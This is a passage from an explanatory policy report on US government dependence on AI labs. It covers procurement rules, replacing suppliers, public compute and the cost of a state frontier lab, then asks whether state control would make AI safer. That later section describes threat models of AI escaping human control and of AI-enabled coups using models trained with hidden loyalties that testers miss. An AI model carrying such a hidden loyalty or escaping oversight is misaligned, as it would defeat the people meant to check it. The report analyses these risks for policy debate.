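The first requirement forbids companies to have even the "capability" to interfere. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off whatever its contract says, so the memorandum, taken literally, would rule out ordinary online access for critical systems. But it lets agencies meet the requirement through "contractual clauses or other means", so some may accept a company's promise not to interfere.

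The memorandum is also vague about the two causes of the dispute with Anthropic. It never uses the phrase "all lawful uses" and doesn't mention refusals trained into a model. Officials could argue that such a refusal prevents the use of a system, and a lab could reply that a model with known limits is working as designed.

An agency can end an offending company's contract "for convenience" without proving a breach, but it normally pays for the work already done. It can also end the contract "for default" by claiming that the contractor failed to perform, and may then charge the contractor the extra cost of a replacement. The contractor can challenge a default termination, so officials would need better evidence for it than for a termination for convenience.

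Experts think the memorandum's effect depends on what agencies put into contracts. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) expect its principles to become contract requirements. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, saw the memorandum as an answer to dependence on single suppliers but was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

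A supplier with no close rival can refuse such a clause. An agency that can't do without the supplier's model will then need a waiver, as the NSA might for Mythos. The memorandum is therefore least effective where the government depends most on one company.

### An agency with 180 days

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a closed model to translate documents, summarise reports and write software, and learns that it must stop in 180 days. The model was the best available when it came out six months ago. The agency can move to a rival closed model already approved for its classified network, or to an open model running on its own chips. The schedule below is illustrative and assumes that the agency has enough chips and engineers.

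| | Rival closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–45 | Agree terms and extend the security approval | Obtain and check the weights, then approve the servers and software |
| Days 46–120 | Connect the model to the agency's systems and test it | The same, plus build the monitoring and user tools that a supplier would normally provide |
| Days 121–180 | Train staff and run both models before switching | The same, with little time to spare |
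| Capability on day 180 | Close to the frontier if the supplier updates it | About 4 months behind with updates, or 10 months behind without them |
| Control gained | New contract terms, but the supplier can still set limits | A permanent copy that the agency can alter and update when it chooses |

The ten months are the four-month lag on day 1 plus the six months of the move. Even so, the agency might lose nothing compared with its old model, because an open model that matches the frontier of four months ago should be slightly better than a closed one released six months ago. The agency does give up the chance of something better still. The estimate is rough, because the four-month average may not hold for the agency's work.

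Prior approval makes a great difference. If the rival took as long to reach the agency as ChatGPT and Grok took to reach GenAI.mil, the agency would miss its deadline by almost three months. Some of the delay on GenAI.mil may have come from negotiations rather than technical work, but the agency would still have no approved model while it waited.

If the rival closed model already has approval, it is therefore the better replacement for most of the work. The open model is better for the few tasks that must continue even if every supplier withdraws. Using both costs more, but the open model would only need to be good enough for those few tasks.

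### Shared clouds, chips and restrictions

One objection to using several suppliers is that they may be less independent than they look. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all signed the 2026 agreements and also share the Pentagon's main cloud contract of 2022. Many rival models run on Nvidia's chips. An agency that adopted Nvidia's Nemotron to rely less on the labs would still depend on Nvidia, which has also invested in Reflection.

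The labs could also refuse the same things. They train their models to decline some of the same requests, and their employees may share objections to military work like those that led Google to leave Project Maven.

How serious this is depends on what goes wrong. If one lab refuses a task, a second lab can help even if both use the same data centre. If the data centre fails, the agency needs a second cloud. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the chips already installed would keep working, giving the government some time to find others. The agency would have to rely on an open model only if all the labs refused. For now, the companies in the May agreements have accepted lawful operational use, so a joint refusal doesn't look imminent.

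The software around the models could be harder to replace than the models. In March the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, although Maven was still using Claude, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Palantir can make it easier to change models by handling the connections itself. But Palantir owns Maven, so the Pentagon may have become less dependent on Anthropic and more dependent on Palantir. Contracts could guarantee that the Pentagon can move its data and connections to another platform, but it would also need staff who knew how.

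## Building and running AI in government

The government can also do some of the labs' work itself. People use "government AI" to mean four different things, and only one of them, training a frontier model from scratch, could let officials do without the labs entirely.

| | What the government needs | Dependence it removes | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting a company's model | Approved servers, chips and a contract | On the company's own servers, if the government holds the weights | On the company for training, updates and permission |
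| Adapting an open-weight model | Servers, engineers and good examples of the task | On a company's permission for each use | On whoever publishes the next base model |
| Training a specialised model | A good dataset, experts in the subject and a moderate amount of compute | On the frontier labs for one task | On the labs for everything else |
| Training a frontier model from scratch | About a gigawatt of compute, hundreds of researchers and tens of billions of dollars | On the labs altogether, if the model is good enough | On chipmakers, power companies and the researchers themselves |

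Hosting a company's model on government computers mainly changes where the model runs. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory's scientists can keep their questions and data on their own machine, but they still depend on OpenAI for improved versions of the model.

Engineers usually adapt a model by training it further on examples of the work it will do, which is called fine-tuning. An agency might fine-tune one of Nvidia's open models on thousands of aircraft maintenance reports. A specialised model can be much smaller than a chatbot because it only has to do one narrow task, such as predicting how hot gas behaves in a fusion reactor.

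### What the Pentagon's "own" models turned out to be

In Bloomberg Government's 17 March 2026 story on replacing Claude, Cameron Stanley said the Pentagon was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments". eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* also printed the remark. Stanley meant that the government owned the computer systems, not that the Pentagon owned the models or was training its own.

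The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models with other companies' models, probably including OpenAI services sold through Amazon's cloud, according to heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. On the day of the Bloomberg story, Emil Michael told a conference that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models and would add Google's Gemini next. He thought the leading models might become increasingly interchangeable, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026).

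The Pentagon was also comparing models from OpenAI, Google and others. From early March, 25 "power users" in five regional commands tried them on a platform separate from Maven, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A senior official said the models answered the same prompts differently, and users got better results when they varied their prompts from model to model. The official would not share any scores. The preferences of 25 people may show which model is pleasant to work with, but they are weak evidence of how often each one makes a rare and dangerous mistake.

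ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government reached GenAI.mil in August. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes them as custom variants of ChatGPT and Grok and puts the platform's active users at 1.7 million. The platform is limited to unclassified work, but most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, a person familiar with OpenAI's military uses told Fortune (2026).

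Hosting can also preserve a supplier's limits on how its models are used. OpenAI's contract for classified networks allows access only through the cloud, according to its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan. She said this ensured that nobody could build the models directly into weapons or sensors, which have to work without a connection. The Pentagon had just dropped Anthropic over a written ban on autonomous weapons, but it accepted a technical arrangement with OpenAI that rules out some of the same uses. OpenAI presented its limit as one on where the model runs, which may have made it easier for Hegseth to accept.

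When the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office in November, he spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence". The announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), describes the office's job as getting AI tools to the armed forces and supporting Maven and a military data platform. It mentions no plan to train a frontier model.

### Models for narrower military jobs

Some start-ups think general chatbots are the wrong product for much of what the armed forces do. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* describes Smack Technologies, which raised $32 million to train models on combat data. Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine, says planners of a raid, for example, must match targets, sensors and aircraft, and schedule one task a set number of seconds before another. He says models like Claude can't do the detailed time and distance calculations.

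A smaller model can also run on a computer that troops carry with them. Sherman Williams, an investor in military start-ups, argues that a model that works on a poor network, even if only 85% as capable, beats one "in a data center you can't reach". He has a financial interest, but his point about networks applies no matter who makes the model. Many of these start-ups adapt open-weight models, which saves them the cost of training a large one.

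In March the Army announced Project Aria, its own effort to develop models and tools for soldiers' practical problems. How much independence the Army gains will depend on who owns the results. If it pays Smack for a planning model and Smack keeps the weights, the Army will still depend on a supplier, though a smaller one.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes that the government lead the development of its own models, perhaps with trusted research institutions. It compares AI to warships, arguing that "we build our own ships". Private yards build the Navy's new ships, but the Navy owns the finished ships, decides where they sail and employs enough engineers to judge the builders' work. Most agencies have much less control over the AI they use.

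Toh and Mullins would begin with the data that military models learn from and process, and the staff who manage it. They don't want the Pentagon to stop buying commercial technology, and they accept that building expertise would be inefficient and expensive at first. Their plan would be cheaper than building a state-owned rival to Claude, and it would make changing models easier because the new one could use data the government already controlled.

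### The problem with training on secrets

Unlike any company, a government lab would have access to the state's secret files. Training a model on them is risky because the model may repeat their contents to anyone who asks in the right way.

Intelligence agencies limit leaks by compartmentalising, which means showing each person only the secrets that their job requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, says that training one model on all of an agency's files would defeat this (German 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). He gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not see secret agents' reports about Chinese weapons, but who could ask the model for the agents' real names.

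The usual way round this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks things up instead of memorising them:

1. The agency puts documents into separate secure libraries, each with its own list of permitted readers.
2. An analyst asks a question, and the system searches only the libraries that this analyst may use.
3. The system gives the relevant passages to an ordinary commercial model running on secure servers.
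4. The model writes an answer from those passages, and the system often deletes the exchange when the session ends.

Retrieval also lets the agency correct mistakes. If it finds that a source lied, it can remove that source's reports from the library the same day. Removing their influence from a trained model is much harder, because training spreads it across billions of numbers.

But a model that only looks things up may miss patterns it would have found by training on the whole archive. The former CIA analyst Emily Harding calls this a Catch-22, since a model that gets too little information "can't do its job". An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but that would take more compute, and each model would be trained on less data.

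Secrecy would also restrict who could work at a state frontier lab. American security clearances normally require citizenship, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States. It would be sensible to train the main model in an unclassified lab and have a small cleared team adapt it on a classified network. The adapted version would have to stay on that network, because anyone who stole its weights might be able to extract the secrets.

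### The Genesis Mission

The largest public AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it. The mission's director, Under Secretary Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research within ten years by combining supercomputers, AI and quantum computing. In *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department says the initiative will build "the world's most powerful scientific platform".

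Genesis mostly hosts companies' models and pays for specialised ones. It received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The last awards of its first year, on 8 October 2026, went to 18 projects (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)). Twelve of these, for work such as a digital copy of a fusion device, share $159 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Commits $1B To US Science*. That is an average of about $13 million each, enough for a good specialised model but not for a frontier one.

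The Genesis Mission's total budget is hard to state because much of it is not new money from Congress. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget. Both chambers rejected that, and Senate appropriators proposed at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil said funding was limiting the mission's impact. He also disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

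The companies' contributions save public money but increase the government's reliance on them. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, scientists connected Google's AlphaEvolve system to Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. AlphaEvolve generates many variations of a program, and the scientists test which run faster and still give correct results. One scientist said that work that might take months or years took days (MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). Google owns AlphaEvolve, although the government owns Frontier. Under Genesis, research teams typically own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it.

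### The laboratories' new machines

Nvidia and the Energy Department announced seven new systems in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and Los Alamos (NVIDIA (2025)). The largest, Solstice, is a joint project with Oracle and will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to TechIntelPro. A year later Nvidia still referred to its "work to build" the department's largest research supercomputer at Argonne and gave no completion date.

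Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two machines for Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform, according to NNSA (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Mission is for classified weapons work and Vision is for unclassified science. In 2025, the laboratory expected Mission to start in late 2027.

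Jensen Huang has said that ten gigawatts of data centres hold four to five million chips. At that ratio, Solstice would draw 200 to 250 megawatts. Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Solstice would be roughly a quarter of that size, large enough to train a serious model. But researchers from many fields share the national laboratories' computers, and a frontier training run could occupy most of Solstice for months.

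Nvidia also pledged $1 billion on 8 October 2026. The company's announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) lists three uses: universities, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government. Press reports, however, linked the pledge to the national laboratories, and *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) describes it as a way of embedding Nvidia's products there. The commitments are "valued at" $1 billion over five years, with no breakdown between cash, chips and services. Even if all of it were cash for federal computing, $200 million a year would be a small part of the cost of a state frontier lab.

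### What Switzerland built

Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a general language model from scratch. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the weights, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can use the model and study how they made it. Meta's and Nvidia's open models usually come with less information about their training data.

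The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers also called weights. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or words and pieces of words, in more than 1,000 languages. They left out material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if it predated the opt-out. They used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. For Apertus this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic's proposed law would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so it would not have covered Apertus.

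The model performed respectably for its size and openness. On general tests it came close to Meta's Llama 3.1, which was then over a year old, but it was well behind the best closed models. A Swiss ministry could use it to summarise letters or translate into Romansh without a foreign company's permission, but it would be a poor choice for finding flaws in military software.

Apertus is therefore good evidence that a public team can build a large language model, but weaker evidence about whether one could keep up with Anthropic, which the Swiss team was not trying to do. The team aimed to make an open and lawful model, and some of its choices about data probably reduced the model's performance. With 25 times as many chips, a team on Solstice could go considerably further if it could attract researchers who knew how to use them.

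### The price of a state frontier lab

The Energy Department already runs laboratories, so creating a state frontier lab would mainly require money from Congress. The estimate below is for one site of about a gigawatt, close to the size of Colossus 2. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of such a site at $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. These figures are rough, because Huang sells the chips and prices change. The staff numbers and other running costs in the estimate are assumptions.

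| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia chips | About $35 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment and the rest | What remains of Huang's figure | $15–25 billion |
| Electricity | One gigawatt all year at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour | $0.6 billion a year |
| Staff | 2,000 people at an average of $1 million | $2 billion a year |
| Data, repairs and security | Assumed | $1 billion a year |
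| **Construction and five years of operation** | | **$68–78 billion** |

OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle about $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing. At that rate, renting one gigawatt for five years would cost about $67 billion, excluding researchers' pay. Renting would spare Congress the large initial bill, but a government lab would then depend on a cloud company.

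Chips also go out of date. Replacing them every five years would cost the lab another $7 billion a year on average, bringing its yearly costs after construction to more than $10 billion. The Energy Department's entire Office of Science, which pays for ten national laboratories and much university research, received $8.4 billion this year, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*.

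| Budget | Size | Time it would take to pay for a $55 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's main programme for scientific computing | About $1 billion in fiscal 2024 | 55 years |
| Office of Science | $8.4 billion a year | 6½ years |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | 4 weeks |

The site would cost far more than the department's present computing budget, but Congress could afford it. It would cost about 6% of one year's defence spending, and a small fraction of what Anthropic's shareholders would want for their company. The government would still begin with an empty data centre and no model. The leading labs also have more than one gigawatt across their sites, so a state lab of this size would probably start behind them.

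The time needed is harder to estimate. xAI bought the main building for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and had nearly a gigawatt running about eighteen months later. The government usually takes longer. The Energy Department announced El Capitan, its most powerful weapons supercomputer, in August 2019 and dedicated it in January 2025. A state lab might save time by building on federal land. The department has already picked four of its sites as suitable for AI data centres, although it was planning to offer them to private developers. If Congress approved the money in 2027, the site might open in 2029 if everything went well, or in 2032 if it took as long as El Capitan.

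The lab would then have to train a competitive model. xAI's history is encouraging, because Musk announced the company in July 2023 and its Grok 3 was competing with the leading models by February 2025. But xAI could hire experienced people from other labs, give them shares and spend billions without waiting for an appropriation.

### Who would employ the researchers

The lab's legal form would determine what its researchers earn and who can give them orders. Congress could choose a civil-service laboratory, staffed by federal employees, or one that the government owns and a contractor runs. It could also sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, usually at a university or nonprofit, or form a joint venture with a company.

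| Form | Pay | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service laboratory | Ordinary salaries stop just below $200,000 | Officials control staff and files directly | Hiring and purchasing are slow |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor sets salaries, within limits on what the agency will reimburse | The state owns the site, and the contractor's staff hold clearances | Hiring is faster, but officials supervise spending closely |
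| Federally funded research centre | Similar to a university's or contractor's | Staff may see both government and company secrets, under strict conflict-of-interest rules | An existing centre can start quickly |
| Joint venture | Commercial, perhaps with shares | The company's managers may see sensitive work | Fastest, if the partner already has a site and a team |

These forms overlap. Contractors operate 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and all 16 also count as federally funded research centres. Some research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are separate from government sites.

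Pay is the civil-service laboratory's main weakness. A researcher who could earn a million dollars at OpenAI would have to accept a cut of about 80%. Contractors can pay more: in 2025 the government would reimburse them up to $671,000 per employee, and agencies can make exceptions to that limit for scientists and engineers. But no public laboratory can offer shares that might rise tenfold. A joint venture with an AI company could, but the company might keep the model weights or insist on its own usage restrictions.

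Contractor operation also suits a government that wants control, because the Energy Department can replace the company that runs a laboratory while keeping the buildings, computers and most of the staff. It has done this twice at Los Alamos, in 2006 and 2018. If an operator refused to let the Pentagon use a model for some lawful purpose, the department could replace the operator and keep the model, though researchers could still refuse or leave.

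### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War used several of these arrangements. The Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, but companies and universities did most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer was director.

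Groves first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to join the Army, and Oppenheimer was willing. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that research would suffer if scientists had to take military orders. Groves gave way, and the laboratory stayed civilian. The university generally based salaries on what people had earned before, so academics did not get rich by coming. Most came because they feared Germany would build the bomb first.

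Secrecy caused another dispute. Groves wanted each person to know only what their own task required. Oppenheimer thought this would slow the work, so he held weekly meetings at which scientists from different groups discussed their problems. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. But one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A state AI lab would also have to choose between restricting information and letting researchers share it. Theft would be a greater risk for the AI lab, because a thief who copied a model's weights would need only enough computers to run them, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium.

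The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the spending, while most went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. In the estimate for an AI lab, the scientists also cost much less than the equipment they need.

After the war, the government kept the contractor system. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because some scientists and officials thought Los Alamos needed competition. Each laboratory could then check the other's designs. If the government built only one AI lab and its model was disappointing, officials would have no second public team to tell them whether a better one was possible, and they would probably have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI.

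The Manhattan Project is weakest as a precedent on recruitment. In 1943 there was no rival bomb company that could offer physicists more money than Los Alamos. An AI researcher who turned down the government in 2026 would have several companies to choose from, and each would probably offer shares.

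## Whether state control would make advanced AI safer

Some people want the government to run frontier AI because they don't trust private companies to do it safely. Others fear a president with sole control of the most powerful AI more than they fear several competing companies. Even if a takeover were legal and cheap, it would make AI safer only if officials protected the models better, resisted the pressure to hurry and did not abuse their new power.

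### Where the argument came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the current debate in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build AGI, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

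Aschenbrenner called this a forecast, but he also thought it was the least bad option. He argued that private labs couldn't keep their models from Chinese spies and that competition would push them to neglect safety. He thought no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He admitted he wasn't confident that a government project would be competent.

That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. By autumn 2026, critics of the technology industry were also calling for public control. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim takes as a model the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company. In the 1920s Congress refused to let Henry Ford have a government dam and factories on the Tennessee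 River, and it later created the TVA instead. Kim is more concerned about private control of computing and electricity than about superintelligence.

### Protecting the weights

Aschenbrenner thought that China could steal the weights of an American superintelligence. To prevent this, he wanted extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, along with physical protection of data centres, which he thought no company could provide alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that every frontier lab is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside. Outsiders can hardly check this, since labs and intelligence agencies rarely discuss such breaches. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop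 a determined state from stealing weights.

But the government could improve security without owning the labs. It could protect several labs at once or make strong security a legal duty, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought expects that a single project would give attackers fewer security systems to target and have more money to spend on each, but that China would attack it harder and perhaps sooner. Merging the labs might therefore do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China.

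The government's own security record is mixed. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. North Korean hackers then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A state lab could draw on the intelligence agencies' experience, but a disloyal employee might still copy its model weights. The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to help the labs with security, but it is a reason for state ownership only if the labs would refuse the necessary restrictions even when the law required them.

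### Racing and slowing down

If the United States is ahead, it has time to stop for a while and work on safety, which Aschenbrenner called spending "some of our lead". A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, but a single national project would have no American rival.

Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of a disaster. Suppose each of five labs had a 2% chance of building a system that escaped human control. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be almost 10%. But a single project that hurried and took a 10% risk would be about as dangerous as the five labs together.

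Forethought thinks the benefit of ending the race between companies may be small. Teams inside one project can race each other too, and companies sometimes compete to look responsible, for example by publishing safety research or examining each other's systems. The government can also slow every lab equally by law, as Amodei proposed. Aschenbrenner replies that AI will at some point change every week, too fast for any regulator, so someone will have to make quick decisions on unclear evidence. This is his best argument for direct control, but it holds only if the person making those decisions is willing to stop development.

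Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is competition with China, and he would still have that reason if the government owned the labs. Forethought also warns that pausing would be politically harder for a project set up to beat China, even if it had a larger lead.

The president might still stop particular models, as his administration did with two of Anthropic's in June. State ownership would also make him responsible for accidents. That might make him more careful, but it would give him a reason to hide small ones.

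Another president might be much more willing to slow down. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A president who agreed with her could probably halt a state project by order, but a lasting halt to private development would need a new law. State ownership would therefore make the pace of AI depend much more on who was president.

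### The power of one president

Aschenbrenner compared private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk command of the nuclear arsenal. He trusted the state more because elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. He wrote that OpenAI's special governance collapsed the first time anyone tested it.

Ackerman objects to companies deciding how much danger is acceptable. He mocks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But Anthropic was suggesting a rule to Congress, which could set a lower threshold without the government owning the company.

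In Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy*, Nolan Higdon argues that private control of AI hides national security matters from the public. Yet by his account of the Nvidia scandal, the administration let Jensen Huang take part in talks with China while knowing that American intelligence believed he had grown close to a Chinese spy. Voters did not have this information, and public ownership would not change that if the president could keep the same things secret.

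Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. No rival would have comparable AI. The project would not have to sell its best models to stay in business, so everyone else might have only weaker ones. It would also work so closely with the president that neither could easily check the other. Forethought is very uncertain about this conclusion, which depends partly on its view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could reasonably accept more concentration of power in return for fewer projects.

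The worst case is a coup, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined for Forethought in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone seizing power normally needs many soldiers and officials to help, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might manage without them. The group could make the systems openly loyal to a leader, or train in a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice. A secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer outside experts would have the skill and access to find it.

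This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for trusting the state. Generals can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will refuse one only if someone has trained it to. In 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all *lawful* purposes, so in principle it could accept a model that refused to help with a coup. But it defended excluding Anthropic partly by arguing that Claude might refuse requests. As officials remove more of a model's ability to refuse, they have to rely more on the restraint of the people giving the orders.

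Aschenbrenner thinks leaving AI in private hands would also be dangerous, because a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. Several labs can restrain each other only as long as none gets far ahead. To limit the gap, Forethought suggests requiring the leading lab to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing effort of its best one.

### Outside criticism

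Much of what the public learned about AI risks in 2026 came from the labs and their staff, including OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. In a classified project, staff who revealed similar problems could go to prison. The Commerce Department's testing centre has already stopped publishing its research, which is some reason to expect a state lab under this administration to be secretive.

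The US nuclear programme shows how state control can go wrong. In December 1949 the government deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air from its Hanford plutonium plant in a secret experiment, and the public found out only in 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The White House would have a similar conflict of interest if it directed both a state AI lab and the lab's testers.

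Companies also keep secrets, and publishing every way around a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a private lab has competitors, customers and sometimes a court looking for its mistakes. A state project would have to set up a replacement for that scrutiny.

### China, innovation and foreign trust

By pooling all its chips, the United States might build AGI sooner and have more time to pause before China caught up. This assumes that the labs could merge quickly and that China would not respond in kind. If moving researchers and combining their systems delayed progress by six months, the labs' lead of about four months over the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, could disappear before the pooled chips made any difference. Forethought adds that China might merge its own labs, try harder to steal weights, or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

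*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay replying to him, says that calling AI a matter of national survival helps to create the race he describes. The Chinese reaction to Amodei supports this a little. The Global Times treated even his call for a slowdown as a plan to hold China back, so Beijing would be unlikely to welcome an American Manhattan Project for AI. But China may already be going as fast as its supply of chips allows. In that case, a merger could enlarge the American lead, as Forethought accepts.

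Adam Thierer objects to state control mainly because of its effect on innovation. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. A government that owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. Anthropic is an example of what might be lost, because its founders left OpenAI after disagreements and started a competitor, which they could not have done under a state monopoly.

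Thierer's argument has less force for people who want AI to advance more slowly, since they might welcome some loss of speed. But a monopoly could hold back safety research too. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

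State control could also make other countries trust American labs less. Gary Marcus's comparison with Huawei was about government shareholdings, but a lab run entirely by Washington would give foreigners more reason for suspicion. Buntz also quotes Simon Koser, co-founder of the start-up Tzafon, who thought that European companies and governments might prefer a European supplier as AI became a matter of national security. Koser was talking about the government's growing role, not ownership. Anthropic's foreign customers had already learned from the June export letter that Washington could cut off their access without owning any shares. If other countries respond by building their own frontier labs, an American monopoly could add competitors to the race.

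### Soft nationalization

Governments often use important technologies without owning them. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet the state mostly just buys them, according to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. The comparison is imperfect because some people fear that advanced AI could copy itself and escape, a risk that power stations don't pose. But it shows that military importance alone doesn't lead to nationalization.

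Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expected an outcome between private independence and a state takeover. They define soft nationalization as measures that increase a government's control over a private industry without full ownership, and they list thirteen groups of them, from inspections and customer lists to board seats and control of chips. They thought officials would adopt more of these measures as security fears grew, and would nationalize completely only as a last resort.

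| What Cheng and Katzke expected or listed in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The US won't slow AI without an international agreement that includes China | True so far |
| Government control grows with concern about national security | Largely true, especially after models became good at hacking |
| Possible measure: officials approve a lab's customers | Officials did this for early users of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
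| Possible measure: the government takes shares in labs | Talks, but no announced stake |
| Possible measures: training licences, government directors, travel limits for researchers | No general requirement of this kind |
| Full nationalization only as a last resort | No takeover, though two years is a short test |

The first prediction is the most impressive, because it held even after the heads of leading labs asked for a slower pace. When Cheng and Katzke wrote, Chinese models were 18 months behind American ones by one estimate. The gap now seems much smaller, which makes a slowdown by the United States alone look riskier.

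Their list of measures did not include barring a supplier as a security risk, which led to the longest legal fight of 2026. They also expected officials to choose the tools that best served national security. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to give up an Anthropic model that its own staff found useful during a war.

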